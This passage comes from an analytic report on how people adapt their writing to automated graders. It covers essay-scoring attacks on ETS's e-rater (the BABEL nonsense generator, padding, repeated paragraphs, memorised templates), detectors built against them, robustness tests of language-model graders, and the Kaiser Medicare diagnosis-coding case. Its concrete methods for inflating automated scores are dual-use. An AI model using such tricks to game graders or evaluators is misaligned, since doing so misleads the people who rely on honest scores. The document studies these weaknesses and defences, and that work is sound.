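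Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that keeping the rules secret is not a robust solution either, because people can work out the rules from the decisions, and insiders have an unfair advantage.

Repeated grading may favour honest effort. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a model by Harris and colleagues in which real improvement carries over to later rounds of grading and gaming does not, which lets the evaluator encourage a wider range of good behaviour. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) considers an endless sequence of tests and looks for conditions under which people who never game do better than people who never improve. Harris and colleagues' assumption fits medical notes badly, because text also carries over. A doctor can invent a foot examination once and copy it into the next ten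 notes, but a real examination takes three minutes every time.

### Why scores pile up at a pass mark

Many graders draw a line instead of paying for each point. A note above the line passes, and a note below it gets a flag. Suppose a pass is worth P to the writer and a higher score is worth nothing extra. A doctor whose true value is already above the line, c, has no reason to stretch. A doctor below it has to add c − t, which costs (c − t)²/(2g), and will do so if that cost is less than P. Rearranged, the condition is:

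c − t < √(2gP)

If P is 1, the cautious doctor from the earlier example will close a gap of up to 1 point, and the bold doctor a gap of up to about 1.7. Both stop at the line, since going further has more downside and no extra reward. Doctors with a wider gap leave their records alone. As a result, records cluster at the line and fewer fall just below it, where the near misses used to be. If doctors can't predict their scores exactly, they will add a small safety margin, which moves the cluster just above the line.

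The same pattern appears in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), whose model also lets people improve. People close to the threshold always prefer manipulation, which may fail, because improvement is certain to work but takes much more effort. People further away will improve if the effort is small enough. The paper suggests a parallel with a report that students who cheat typically have higher grades, but the comparison is loose, since good students may cheat for many reasons.

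A threshold can do harm even when it penalises something bad. In *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) model writers who face software that flags text as AI-written if one feature, such as the frequency of words like "delve", exceeds a threshold. Each writer chooses how much of the work to give to a language model and how much to edit the result. Some writers give up AI help that would have improved other aspects of the text, so the text has less of the penalised feature but is worse overall. Others use the language model more than before, because they are already editing out the penalised feature and can benefit more from what the model does well.

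Their model also predicts that a penalised feature will become more common and then decline, and the team found this pattern in the vocabulary of scientific abstracts. This supports the prediction about the feature the detector targets, but the surprising results about quality and AI use remain theoretical.

A cluster of scores at the threshold is useful to anyone investigating graded records, because they can detect it without access to the visits. It is good evidence that writers are responding to the threshold, but much weaker evidence about their honesty, since adding true details produces the same cluster as adding invented ones.

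### Captions for a human or for ChatGPT

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, tested whether people write differently when they expect a machine to grade their work. In November 2024 they recruited 208 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that finds research participants. Each person wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 images of daily life, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. The team told 103 of them that a graduate student would grade the captions and 105 that ChatGPT would. Neither group knew about the other, and a line at the bottom of the screen named the grader throughout.

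Everyone knew that captions would be judged on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were. Participants earned $8 for taking part and another $1 for each caption ranked in the top 30% for its image. Because the share of winners was fixed, it made no difference whether people expected ChatGPT to grade leniently or harshly.

ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded all the captions, giving up to 3 points for each criterion, regardless of which grader the writer had expected. ChatGPT scored one criterion at a time because in early tests it had sometimes given several criteria the same grade and justification.

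| | Writing for a human | Writing for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 229 | 251 |
| Average time per caption (seconds) | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT (of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from graduate students (of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote more in less time and pasted text about twice as often, which the researchers treat as a sign of outside help. ChatGPT gave these captions lower grades than the others, while the graduate students gave them slightly higher ones.

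Length accounts for part of the disagreement. An extra 100 characters was associated with about 1 more point from the students and half a point from ChatGPT. At that rate, the additional 22 characters should have added about 0.2 points to the students' scores, but the captions gained only 0.1. After Almog and colleagues controlled for length, captions written for ChatGPT scored 12% to 21% of a standard deviation lower with both kinds of grader, depending on the measure.

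That adjusted result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the expected grader also affected caption length. A 250-character caption was unusually long for someone writing for a human but ordinary for someone writing for ChatGPT, so comparing captions of equal length may mean comparing different sorts of people. The unadjusted advantage in the students' grades is also weak evidence, since it came from two of the three students and disappeared when the researchers analyzed pasted and unpasted captions separately. The evidence that the expected grader changed length and pasting is stronger.

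The participants also seem to have misjudged the graders. The researchers suspect that people kept captions short for human graders because they expected humans to like concision, but the human graders rewarded length more than ChatGPT did. Even with the criteria on the screen, participants may have relied on their own assumptions about what a grader would want.

Perhaps people care more about impressing a person than a machine. When asked how happy a high score from their grader made them, apart from the money, people graded by a human averaged 4.41 out of 5 and people graded by ChatGPT averaged 4.09. In terms of the theoretical model, human approval may be a reward for good work that an employer loses when it automates the grading. But ChatGPT graded everything for $11.67, plus a day of programming and running the script, while the three students cost $6,480.

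The experiment also gives a reason to distrust what people report about their own writing. The researchers asked two questions whose answers could not reduce anyone's pay. Only 13 of the 208 people said they had used a tool like ChatGPT. But when offered a dollar for correctly predicting whether detection software would mark any of their captions as AI-written, 29 predicted that it would.

Both kinds of grader had the image, so they could in principle catch an invented detail, unlike software that has only the note. But the published grades combine accuracy with interest and effort, so they don't show whether people told ChatGPT more falsehoods.

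### Describing oneself to an algorithm

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) examined what people think a machine will rate highly. In 12 studies with 13,342 participants, people emphasized their analytical side and played down intuition and feeling when they expected an AI or an algorithm to assess them.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college and were told that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. On a scale from 1 to 7, those told it would be an AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82) than those told it would be a person. The gap in analytical ratings was 0.44 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The groups differed far more, by 1.23 standard deviations, in how much weight they believed the assessor would give to analytical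 qualities, with the AI group expecting more.

The effect on self-description was 0.30 standard deviations among 1,166 people from a representative American sample, and between 0.22 and 0.72 in four replications. It was 0.25 among 278 freelancers who applied for a real event-planning job, although the researchers could not guarantee random assignment there.

In a stronger test, 1,789 people had something to gain, because their answers decided whether they could join a research pool. They ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. Lower totals for the four analytical ranks meant a more analytical self-description, and an even mixture would give 18. The median total was 18 with a person as assessor and 16 with an algorithm, a clear but small shift.

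One study included people who described themselves without any assessment, the closest these experiments come to a reward of zero. They averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 under human assessment and 5.85 under AI assessment. People therefore adjusted to both assessors, but more than twice as much to the AI. Goergen and colleagues also calculated that, if an employer required a score above 6, 27% of participants would qualify only under AI assessment. People rarely give identical answers twice, so some of them might have crossed that line between two surveys anyway, and the figure probably overstates the AI label's effect.

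The best evidence that beliefs cause the effect comes from attempts to change those beliefs. Participants who first had to consider how their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong gave rankings similar to those of people with a human assessor. Those who had to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition presented themselves as less analytical than people with a human assessor did. Telling people that AI would handle the early stages and a human would make the final decision reduced the effect without removing it. An employer that explains its grader may therefore replace one distortion with another.

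Most of these comparisons, like Almog and colleagues', are between an AI assessor and a human one. A clinic that starts grading notes nobody graded before makes a different and possibly bigger change. Applicants describing themselves also have more room to adapt honestly than clinicians writing notes. An applicant can honestly emphasise logic to one assessor and intuition to another, but a clinician can't honestly record checking a patient's foot pulses without having done so.

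### Reports that can be false

Experiments on cheating come closer to professional records because they have a correct answer. In a common version, people privately see the result of a die roll and report it, earning more for higher numbers. According to a review in Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, the share who report completely honestly is usually between 40% and nearly 70%. Some of the others exaggerate a little, and some claim the maximum. This supports the assumption that does the most damage in the model, that people differ widely in how willing they are to exaggerate.

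Earlier experiments, in which nobody could detect a lie, had found that people cheated more when reporting to a machine than to a human. Protte and Mir Djawadi added a chance of being checked and a substantial fine. They varied whether a human or a machine did the checking and whether participants knew how the process worked. Cheating did not differ significantly between human and machine when the rules were transparent, but people overstated significantly more to the machine when the rules were ambiguous. Fewer of them exaggerated moderately, and more either reported honestly or claimed the maximum.

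An opaque grader could do similar damage to records if it splits writers into those who stay honest and those who exaggerate freely, because scores are hard to correct when writers differ this much. The split also counts against the model's assumption that reluctance to lie grows smoothly with the size of the lie, which predicts moderate exaggeration. But the experiment involved a single decision about a random number, and the researchers deliberately left out civic duty and harm to other people. A doctor who invents a finding may injure a patient and lose a licence, so we can infer little about how much cheating happens in clinics from the amounts seen in the experiment.

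*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that some people falsely claimed to have done work themselves. Participants solved tasks with AI advice available, and without a bonus they accepted the AI's suggestion without trying the task about half the time (50.5%). A flat bonus for solving tasks themselves cut this to 13.0%. But some participants who were offered the bonus chose to solve the task and then submitted the AI's answer to collect the money. They were recorded as having worked independently, much as a medical note can credit a doctor with an examination that never took place.

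No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned professionals to an automated grader and then compared their records with what happened. Researchers could run such an experiment by sending actors with scripted symptoms to doctors who had agreed to take part, and checking each note against a recording of the visit.

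## What essay scoring shows about writing for a machine

Students have been writing for automated graders much longer than doctors have. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American company that runs the GRE exam for graduate schools and the TOEFL test of English, has scored essays with its program e-rater since 1999. Critics and the company's own researchers have tried hard to fool it, so essay scoring has a long history of attacks and fixes.

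### How e-rater turns an essay into a score

E-rater is a regression grader, so it converts an essay into numbers and adds them up. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version with ten features. Four are error rates for grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Two come from a program that labels the parts of an essay as introduction, thesis, main point, support or conclusion. "Organization" measures how far the essay falls short of a five-paragraph model with three supported main points, and "development" is the average length of the labelled parts. Two measure how rare and how long the words are. The last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of essays that people have already graded.

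For each feature, the program subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. It then adds up the weighted features and rescales the total to match the average and spread of a human grader's scores. ETS can take the weights from a regression on human grades or let experts set them. Organization and development usually count most, while the two features that compare vocabulary make up about 15% of the total weight. None of the ten features tests whether a statement is true or an argument makes sense.

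Attali and Burstein tried to keep length out of the features, but it still affects the error rates. The program adds one to each error count before dividing by the number of words, because the next step takes a logarithm, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Flawless essays of 250 and 500 words therefore get error rates of 1/250 and 1/500, so the longer one appears to have fewer errors per word.

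E-rater does well on ordinary essays. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS research, reports a study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students in which e-rater and a human grader came within one point of each other 93% of the time, compared with 99% for two humans. E-rater is also consistent. When nearly 2,000 school students each wrote two essays, its scores for the two correlated at 0.59, about the same as the average of two human graders (0.58).

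High agreement with human graders is weaker evidence than it sounds. Attali and Burstein themselves point out that a program that only counted words would agree with human graders almost as well as those graders agree with each other, and "clearly, such a system is not valid". Word counts predict grades because good writers tend to write more in a timed exam, and that holds only while few people pad their essays. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at MIT and a persistent critic of e-rater, compares this to walls of books, which suggest that a house's owner is well read even though interior decorators can buy books by the foot.

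Agreement rates are also averages over whatever essays people happened to submit. If one essay in a thousand exploits the program, misjudging every such essay lowers the agreement rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Someone has to write such essays on purpose to learn how the program treats them.

### Experts and a nonsense generator

ETS ran such a test early on, inviting specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software to write essays that would score higher or lower than they deserved (*Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001). According to Wendler and Bridgeman, the specialists got undeservedly high scores on 26 of 30 essays and undeservedly low scores on 10 of 24. A position statement against machine scoring by NCTE (2013), an American association of English teachers, adds that e-rater and human readers scored within one point of each other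 on 65% of these essays, compared with 92% among the human readers.

Repeating the same paragraphs several times, sometimes with a slightly reworded first sentence, was one of the crudest tricks, but it worked very well. Other writers got top marks by using key phrases from the question and simply agreeing with it, though the task was to analyse it. E-rater scored essays too low when they used subtle transitions and frequent literary allusions. ETS later added flags that send repetitive essays to human graders, and Powers and colleagues warned about relying on e-rater alone when the stakes are high.

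In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates took four weekly meetings to build a program that wrote essays for automated scoring. Their work answered a possible defense of such scoring, that the people who had fooled it were experts and that students could not do the same. The program, the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator (BABEL), took one to three keywords and produced grammatical nonsense full of rare words. One sentence about snow and holidays reads "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

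MY Access!, a commercial writing tutor, gave a BABEL essay 5.4 out of 6, according to Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper*. MY Access! used the same scoring technology as the second reader on the GMAT, a business school admissions exam. Marketplace (2014) reported that an online grading tool sold to schools gave a score of 5.6 to a BABEL essay about teaching.

Perelman also paid to submit BABEL essays to a GRE practice site that used e-rater. *BABEL Generator* lists the scores for 38 essays, all of which got at least 4 out of 6. Length mattered a lot. Of the 21 essays with 950 words or more, 14 got a 6, compared with only 2 of the 17 shorter essays. All four essays that got a 4 had fewer than 540 words. Perelman had made the longer essays by randomly mixing the paragraphs of two nonsense essays. The site rejected one further essay, of 1,071 words, with a warning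 that it was too long to score accurately.

Outsiders may find such tests harder to run now. Perelman says ETS later offered access to e-rater only if it could review any resulting publication and have its name removed. He calls this censorship, which ETS denied, by his own mocking account.

### A detector for nonsense

ETS responded to BABEL by developing a detector. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. A 2016 version with a new measure of coherence scored some of them lower, but Cahill and colleagues still considered the scores much too high.

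They then trained a classifier on e-rater's own features to tell BABEL essays from real ones. It made no mistakes on 41,260 essays outside its training data, slightly more than half of them nonsense. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged 90, or about one in 4,800, according to the paper's breakdown by task (the abstract says 76, which is the figure for one of the five tasks). Human graders had given all but one of the flagged essays the lowest score or judged them impossible to score. In a high-stakes exam, a flag would only send the essay to another human, so a false alarm would do the student little harm.

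The classifier did so well because BABEL used such rare words that its vocabulary measure did not overlap with the students' at all. E-rater's formula had added points for rare words without checking whether any student writes like that. If someone memorises twenty impressive words and uses them in an otherwise normal essay, the essay stays within the students' range, and this detector has no basis for flagging it. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that essays with only some nonsense in them would be harder to identify, though they also doubt that such essays would fool e-rater as well.

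They describe an earlier ETS experiment that gives some support to that doubt. Researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the scores did not change. Perelman objects that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words. That is a fair objection, but the result still suggests that using a short list of fancy words does not raise most students' scores.

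### Perelman's reply and the company's case

In a 2020 article, Perelman argues that the detector solves "a problem that does not exist", since no student can run BABEL, a demonstration program, in an exam room. Perelman thinks the real danger is that coaches teach students to supply the features that e-rater rewards, such as length and rare words, while students whose families can't pay for coaching believe the official advice to concentrate on critical thinking.

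Perelman's best example of coaching is older than e-rater. In 1983, Kenneth Bruffee described a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College in which paragraph after paragraph used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order. Human readers graded these essays, so automated scoring cannot have caused the pattern. The readers noticed it at once, but Perelman argues that a program would have rewarded it.

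ETS's main defence is that e-rater doesn't decide GRE scores. Wendler and Bridgeman describe a "check score" system in which a person grades every essay and e-rater only checks that grade. If the two disagree, a second person reads the essay, and the final score comes from the human grades alone. Under this system, a student who fools e-rater gains only a second human reader. But Perelman quotes an ETS web page that describes a different rule, under which the final score is the average of the human and machine scores when the two closely agree.

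The difference matters to anyone who wants to game the exam. Suppose that under averaging a gap of one point counts as close agreement. A student whose essay deserves a 3 but gets a 4 from e-rater ends up with 3.5. A nonsense essay gets a 1 from the human and a 5 from e-rater, and the gap brings in a second human, who also gives it a 1. Averaging therefore rewards mild gaming but not extreme gaming, which supports Perelman's view that coaching is a bigger worry than BABEL.

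ETS can fairly add that human graders are a poor standard to measure against. They get tired and disagree, and a second human opinion on every essay is expensive. Perelman's demand that ETS stop using e-rater for TOEFL and teacher-certification essays would be easier to accept if he had figures showing how many real scores e-rater had distorted. BABEL could not produce those figures, because it shows only that a grader can be fooled. Finding out how many students try to fool e-rater, and how much they gain, would take evidence from real exams.

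### What test-takers do

The best evidence comes from the Pearson Test of English (PTE), which people take to qualify for jobs, university courses and visas. In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, a paper from Pearson, Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) describe a trade in templates, which are complete essays that test-takers memorise, with blanks for the topic. The opening of one they found online includes "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by the first blank. Social media influencers and test-preparation companies promote templates like this as a sure way to a high score.

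In one set of 4,000 PTE essays, two readers each looked for templated language, and both found it in about 60% of the essays. Samant and colleagues do not present the set as a random sample, so the share among all candidates could be much lower. The two readers disagreed on almost a quarter of the essays. Many candidates mix memorised passages with their own sentences, and a reader who sees a template for the first time often assumes the writer composed it. The reader realises that earlier essays used the template only after seeing nearly the same wording several times.

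Pearson's detector compares each essay with a list of known template passages and measures how much of the text is left over. In a test on 106 essays, it caught 32 of the 55 that people had labelled heavily templated and raised no false alarms on the other 51. Pearson set it to be cautious to avoid punishing honest candidates, but this detector still missed 42% of the heavily templated essays. ETS's detector could catch every essay written by BABEL, but candidates don't use that program, whereas they do use templates.

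After each release of a new detector, the share of essays it caught jumped and then fell over the following months. Recent essays and online forums showed that candidates had switched to new templates rather than given them up. Forum users wrote that the "algorithm had changed". This is stronger evidence of writing for a machine than the existence of templates, which could be aimed at human graders as much as at software, because the writing changed in response to the software. Frankel and Kartik's model predicts this cycle of refitting and response. Pearson withheld the dates and percentages to protect its business, so outsiders can't tell how large the swings were.

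Samant and colleagues also report that online coaching videos increasingly tell candidates a template alone won't get a high score. The videos say candidates must also address the question and fill the blanks with correct English of more than a word or two. This change is hopeful because a candidate who can do all that has learned some English. The paper doesn't show that candidates followed the advice, or how many points templates had earned them.

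GRE essay scores give an indirect clue about writing for a machine. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human graders did. Essays from Taiwan, which shares the language, showed no such gap, so the way Chinese speakers generally write English is unlikely to explain it. ETS researchers quoted by Perelman suggested that mainland coaching schools have students memorise large chunks of text, which e-rater scores highly for grammar and structure but human graders notice is slightly off topic. Later ETS work also pointed to more ordinary causes. Compared with human graders, e-rater penalises grammatical errors too little and gives too much credit for length. The gap is therefore consistent with the coaching explanation but doesn't establish it.

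Coaches know what e-rater measures. The test-preparation company PowerScore tells GRE candidates that it evaluates "How You Write, Not What You Think". There is less evidence from classrooms. Perelman says that Criterion, the version of e-rater that schools use for feedback, flags any paragraph with fewer than four sentences. A pupil can clear that flag by adding an empty sentence, much as the family doctor cleared hers, but Perelman gives no figures on how often pupils do this.

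### Polished text and newer graders

Language models have made it easier for students to supply the features that e-rater counts. *AI-generated Essays* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) compared essays by popular language models with essays by people. The company's account of the work, *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026), reports that e-rater scored the AI essays higher than human graders did. The AI essays had excellent grammar and structure even when their arguments were limited.

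Hao says this does not make e-rater flawed. The program learned from human writers, among whom good grammar usually went with good reasoning, and AI has weakened that connection. This explanation of the error is convincing, but it is close to Perelman's long-standing criticism that the program measures features that tend to accompany good writing but that writers can produce without it. Hao recommends screening for AI text where the rules forbid it and giving more weight to evidence and reasoning. The problem mostly affects unsupervised assignments, because exam centres can keep AI tools out.

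Graders built on language models resist the old tricks much better. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested one that scores short answers about workplace and social dilemmas, such as how two friends leading a project together should handle a disagreement. A language model identifies relevant behaviour in each answer, and a regression turns the findings into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 real answers in several ways and rescored them.

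| Change to the answer | Average score (of 5) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Sentence naming the skill under test | 3.09 |
| Restatement of the scenario | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence promising a respectful approach | 3.28 |

In an earlier study of a grader built on an older kind of neural network, repeating an answer raised its score by 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. In the later study, repetition lowered the score. Spelling mistakes made little difference until random edits had changed about a third of the characters, and answers to the wrong question lost many points.

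Only the stock sentence helped. It was a promise to approach the situation "in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner", and it added 0.17 points on average, a very small effect. The spread of scores also shrank, which suggests that weaker answers gained more than strong ones. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that makes the system. They tried only one stock sentence, so a coach with time to experiment might find better ones. The sentence is at least relevant, unlike a repeated paragraph, but candidates can memorise it, and the grader can't measure whether they would behave that way.

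A grader is even harder to fool when it has a correct answer to compare against. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that graded free-text answers against a reference answer. Guesswork and wordiness did not raise scores and often lowered them. Graders that had to choose between "correct" and "incorrect" were harder to fool than graders that could give partial credit.

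Gaming is harder to define when the writer also gets useful criticism. *Review Arcade*, a 2026 study of AI reviewers for research papers, put papers through ten rounds of AI review and AI editing. The AI reviewer's score rose for 36% of the papers, stayed the same for 42% and fell for 22%. Since so many scores fell, some of the rises were probably chance too. The study leaves open whether the gains came from better papers or from gaming, because clearer wording can raise a score without improving the research. A clinic that let doctors revise their notes until the score rose would face the same question.

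### From essays to professional records

A hospital that buys a grader will usually see figures on how well it agrees with human reviewers. The history of e-rater suggests also asking how the grader scores notes that someone has deliberately padded, copied or filled with stock phrases. Hospitals that use AI scribes also have reason to check how it scores the scribe's drafts, because a grader trained on notes typed by clinicians may overrate them, just as e-rater overrated AI essays.

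The check-score system is harder to copy because it relies on a person reading every essay and giving the grade that counts. A hospital that scores thousands of notes a day, as NYU Langone does, uses software largely to avoid that reading, so nobody is there to overrule an inflated score.

Professionals also get much more practice than students. A candidate may sit an English test two or three times, so the trade in essay templates depends on coaches who collect experience from many people. A doctor who writes twenty notes a day with a live flag on the screen can see each time which wording clears it, and can learn that wording without deciding to game the system. The same volume of writing might help an investigator, who can compare hundreds of notes by one doctor, while Pearson has only a few essays by each candidate. But a memorised essay misrepresents the candidate's English, whereas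 a doctor who writes the same sentence about every pair of healthy feet may be telling the truth each time. A template detector would flag that doctor and miss one who invents a different finding for each patient.

The largest difference is that most exam essays do not report an event. If a student argues badly for cooperation over competition, an attentive reader can find the whole failure in the text. Better graders could therefore close the gap that BABEL exposed just by reading more as people do. But reading a clinical note better does not reveal that a foot examination was invented. Khatore and colleagues' graders resisted manipulation because they had been given the right answer, which software that grades clinical notes normally lacks.

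## How payment algorithms changed the diagnoses doctors wrote down

The US Medicare program pays private insurers more when their members' records list more illnesses. The current type of payment formula dates from 2004, and insurers were using computers to search charts for diagnoses long before language models could write a note. Lawsuits, government estimates and academic studies have since documented in unusual detail how the recorded diagnoses changed.

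### What a diagnosis is worth

Medicare gives every member of a private plan a risk score, and a score of 1.0 stands for average expected costs. The score starts from age, sex and similar characteristics and goes up with each qualifying diagnosis:

payment = base × (value of age, sex and so on + values of the diagnoses)

The Department of Justice's *United States' Amended Complaint-in-Intervention* (2022), filed against the health group Kaiser Permanente, gives an example. The base payment is $10,000 a year, and the patient's age and other characteristics are worth 0.60, so the insurer gets $6,000 if the record lists no illness. A diagnosis worth 0.30 raises the payment to $9,000, and another worth 0.20 raises it to $11,000. Each year's diagnoses determine the next year's payment.

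A diagnosis qualifies for payment only if a doctor documented it as the result of a face-to-face visit that year. For an ordinary office visit, the patient must have had the condition at the time, and it must have needed or affected care at that visit. Suspected conditions don't count, and past ones have separate codes that rarely add to the payment.

Whoever submits a code for payment is therefore claiming both that the patient has the illness and that it mattered on the day of the visit. Much of the argument about Kaiser arises because a patient can have an illness that didn't matter that day.

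### From a chest x-ray to a payment

Kaiser, based in California, runs health plans and hospitals and works with medical groups that contract only with its health plans. The complaint quotes Kaiser's internal emails, training slides and audits at length, but it presents the government's side, and no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

In one of its examples, a patient saw a doctor in Northern California in March 2012 about rib pain when coughing. The doctor ordered a chest x-ray. The radiologist's report mentioned aortic atherosclerosis, a hardening of the body's largest artery, as an incidental finding. The doctor told the patient the same day that the x-rays looked normal.

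Almost three months later, a "data quality trainer" sent the doctor a query from a computer search of patients' files. The trainer asked the doctor to reread the x-ray report, consider aortic atherosclerosis and, if the doctor agreed, amend the March note. Two weeks later the doctor wrote an addendum containing only the name of the diagnosis. Kaiser submitted the code, and Medicare paid it an extra $2,780.16 for that patient the following year. The government found no sign in the record that anyone had told the patient.

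According to the complaint, Kaiser's Northern California medical group told radiologists to note any calcium in the aorta, however insignificant, and to call it aortic atherosclerosis. The group tracked how well each radiologist complied. Software then searched the x-ray reports for those words, so to some extent it was finding wording that Kaiser had ordered rather than discovering disease.

Kaiser also searched lab results, drug lists and notes for conditions that nobody had diagnosed. A programme called "refresh" listed diagnoses from the past few years that no doctor had recorded again in the current year. In Colorado, Kaiser paid doctors to read charts for new diagnoses. That project sent 10,900 queries in 2014 and got 9,432 addenda back, which Kaiser valued at $17.4 million.

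### What the searches left out

The complaint alleges that Kaiser searched only for conditions that raised its payments, and did not run the searches on its patients on traditional Medicare, where the government pays for each service and the extra diagnoses would not have raised payments. When two auditors discussed searching for a condition linked to a cancer with a high death rate, a manager replied that the strategy covered only conditions in the payment formulas. Chart readers in Colorado had instructions not to send a query if another diagnosis in the same payment category was already on file, because a second one would not raise the payment.

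The searches also tended to miss evidence against a diagnosis. Kaiser might run one in January and send the resulting query after a visit in June, without anyone checking what the doctor had found at that visit. An orthopaedic physician assistant who had examined an obese patient's sore knee added malnutrition to the note after a prompt. The patient's own doctor, prompted about the same diagnosis, had written that the patient was not malnourished.

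The queries closely followed what Medicare paid for. When Medicare stopped paying for a diagnosis of hypoxia, or low blood oxygen, Colorado staff identified patients on oxygen and asked their doctors to consider diagnoses that it did pay for, though nothing about the patients' lungs had changed. One was obesity hypoventilation syndrome, a breathing disorder of obese people. A doctor added it to the record of a woman who was clearly underweight, at five feet nine inches tall and 108 pounds.

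### Why it was easier to say yes

In Northern California, a doctor who agreed with a query usually only had to write an addendum, while one who disagreed had to justify the refusal in writing, often to several reviewers who had not seen the patient. When one facility wanted to stop reviewing every refusal, a manager objected that doctors who knew this would be "less likely to go to the trouble" of recording the diagnosis.

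Kaiser also gave doctors wording for the addenda. Typing ".DXOMITTED" inserted a sentence that began with the doctor's claim to have reviewed the note and recalled the visit. Doctors sometimes used it months after the visit. In one case, a doctor saw a patient for a cough in August 2014. A different doctor ordered an x-ray that December, and the first doctor then used it to add aortic atherosclerosis to the August visit. The addendum openly gave the x-ray's date, but a finding from December cannot have affected care in August.

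Financial incentives pushed in the same direction. From 2012, according to the complaint, 60% of each Northern California facility's performance allocation depended on refreshing old diagnoses and 40% on how well it captured four conditions: malnutrition, chronic kidney disease, aortic atherosclerosis and diabetes with neurological complications. The invented family doctor added the last of these to clear a flag. Kaiser gave facilities a target prevalence for each condition, even though a clinic can't decide how many of its patients have kidney disease.

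In the model of overstatement described earlier, the allocation raised the reward for adding a diagnosis, and the ready-made wording reduced the effort. The refusal process also imposed a burden on doctors who left the record alone, which the simple model doesn't include.

### How much changed, and the complaint's arithmetic

Northern California doctors added aortic atherosclerosis by addendum 44 times in 2009, 67 times in 2010 and about 10,500 times in 2012. Before the campaign, about 2% of Kaiser's Medicare Advantage patients in California had the diagnosis, about the same share as in traditional Medicare there. By 2018, over 40% of Kaiser's patients had it.

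Between 2009 and 2018, more than 12,500 doctors added nearly 500,000 diagnoses by addendum, an average of about four a year each. Some added hundreds, but few would have stood out, so an auditor looking for individual cheats would have missed most of the change.

In January, 13% of the diagnoses that doctors added by addendum related to visits more than 90 days earlier. In December, as the deadline for the year's targets approached, over half did. Some of this increase is expected, since by December there are many more old visits from the same year to go back to. It is still good evidence that people were adding diagnoses to meet the deadline, though it doesn't show how many of the diagnoses were wrong.

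According to the complaint, Kaiser's average risk score rose from slightly below 1.0 in 2004 to 1.16 in 2014, bringing in roughly 30% more revenue per patient. Payment is proportional to the score, so a rise from 0.99 to 1.16 would bring in only 17% more. The 30% figure works if "slightly below 1.0" means 0.90, the figure the complaint gives for most Kaiser regions (1.16 ÷ 0.90 = 1.29).

Even with the right starting point, the 30% rise includes every reason the average went up over ten years, such as members getting older or doctors recording illnesses they should have recorded before, so it does not estimate improper payment. The figure for addenda is more useful, with payments in the range of $1 billion, or about $2,000 per diagnosis, though it still includes some addenda that were proper.

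An audit of addenda would miss some of the effect. About 100,000 of the diagnoses added through addenda were aortic atherosclerosis, worth $2,500 to $3,000 each, or at most $300 million in total. Yet the complaint puts the extra revenue from that diagnosis at more than $500 million in California alone, so much of the growth must have come from diagnoses that doctors wrote in the original note. Kaiser gave doctors lists of old diagnoses before visits, with an on-screen pushpin marking the ones that brought in money.

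### What Kaiser's auditors found

In 2015 the Northern California group audited more than 27,000 addenda. It judged only about a quarter of all entries accurate, and only 21% of those for aortic atherosclerosis.

The audit mostly tested whether the diagnosis had anything to do with the visit. Its reasons for failing an entry included a missing link to the visit and a delay of more than a month, and either could apply to a patient with a badly calcified aorta. The result therefore doesn't show that four in five of those patients had healthy aortas.

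Some entries were factually wrong. The auditors found diagnoses of morbid obesity in patients whose recorded weight ruled it out, and a follow-up audit in 2016 found hundreds of addenda that the visit notes contradicted. The problem was especially bad for cachexia, a severe wasting that accompanies diseases such as cancer. When doctors added it after a query, the documentation was missing or contradicted the definition more than 90% of the time. Doctors in Northern California, which had a cachexia campaign, added the diagnosis by addendum over 120 times as often as doctors in Southern California and Colorado, which had none. Differences in health between the regions could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

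Kaiser affiliates agreed in January 2026 to pay $556 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. The settlement covers alleged conduct from 2009 to 2018 and includes no finding of liability. Kaiser said it settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a long court case, and described the matter as a dispute over interpreting Medicare's documentation requirements.

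That description fits many of the failed atherosclerosis entries, where the patient probably had the illness and the dispute was over whether it belonged in that visit's record. It is a much worse fit for the underweight woman whose record listed an obesity disorder. Kaiser's position is also awkward because its own 2008 guidance, according to the complaint, told staff not to submit diagnoses the doctor hadn't considered during the visit.

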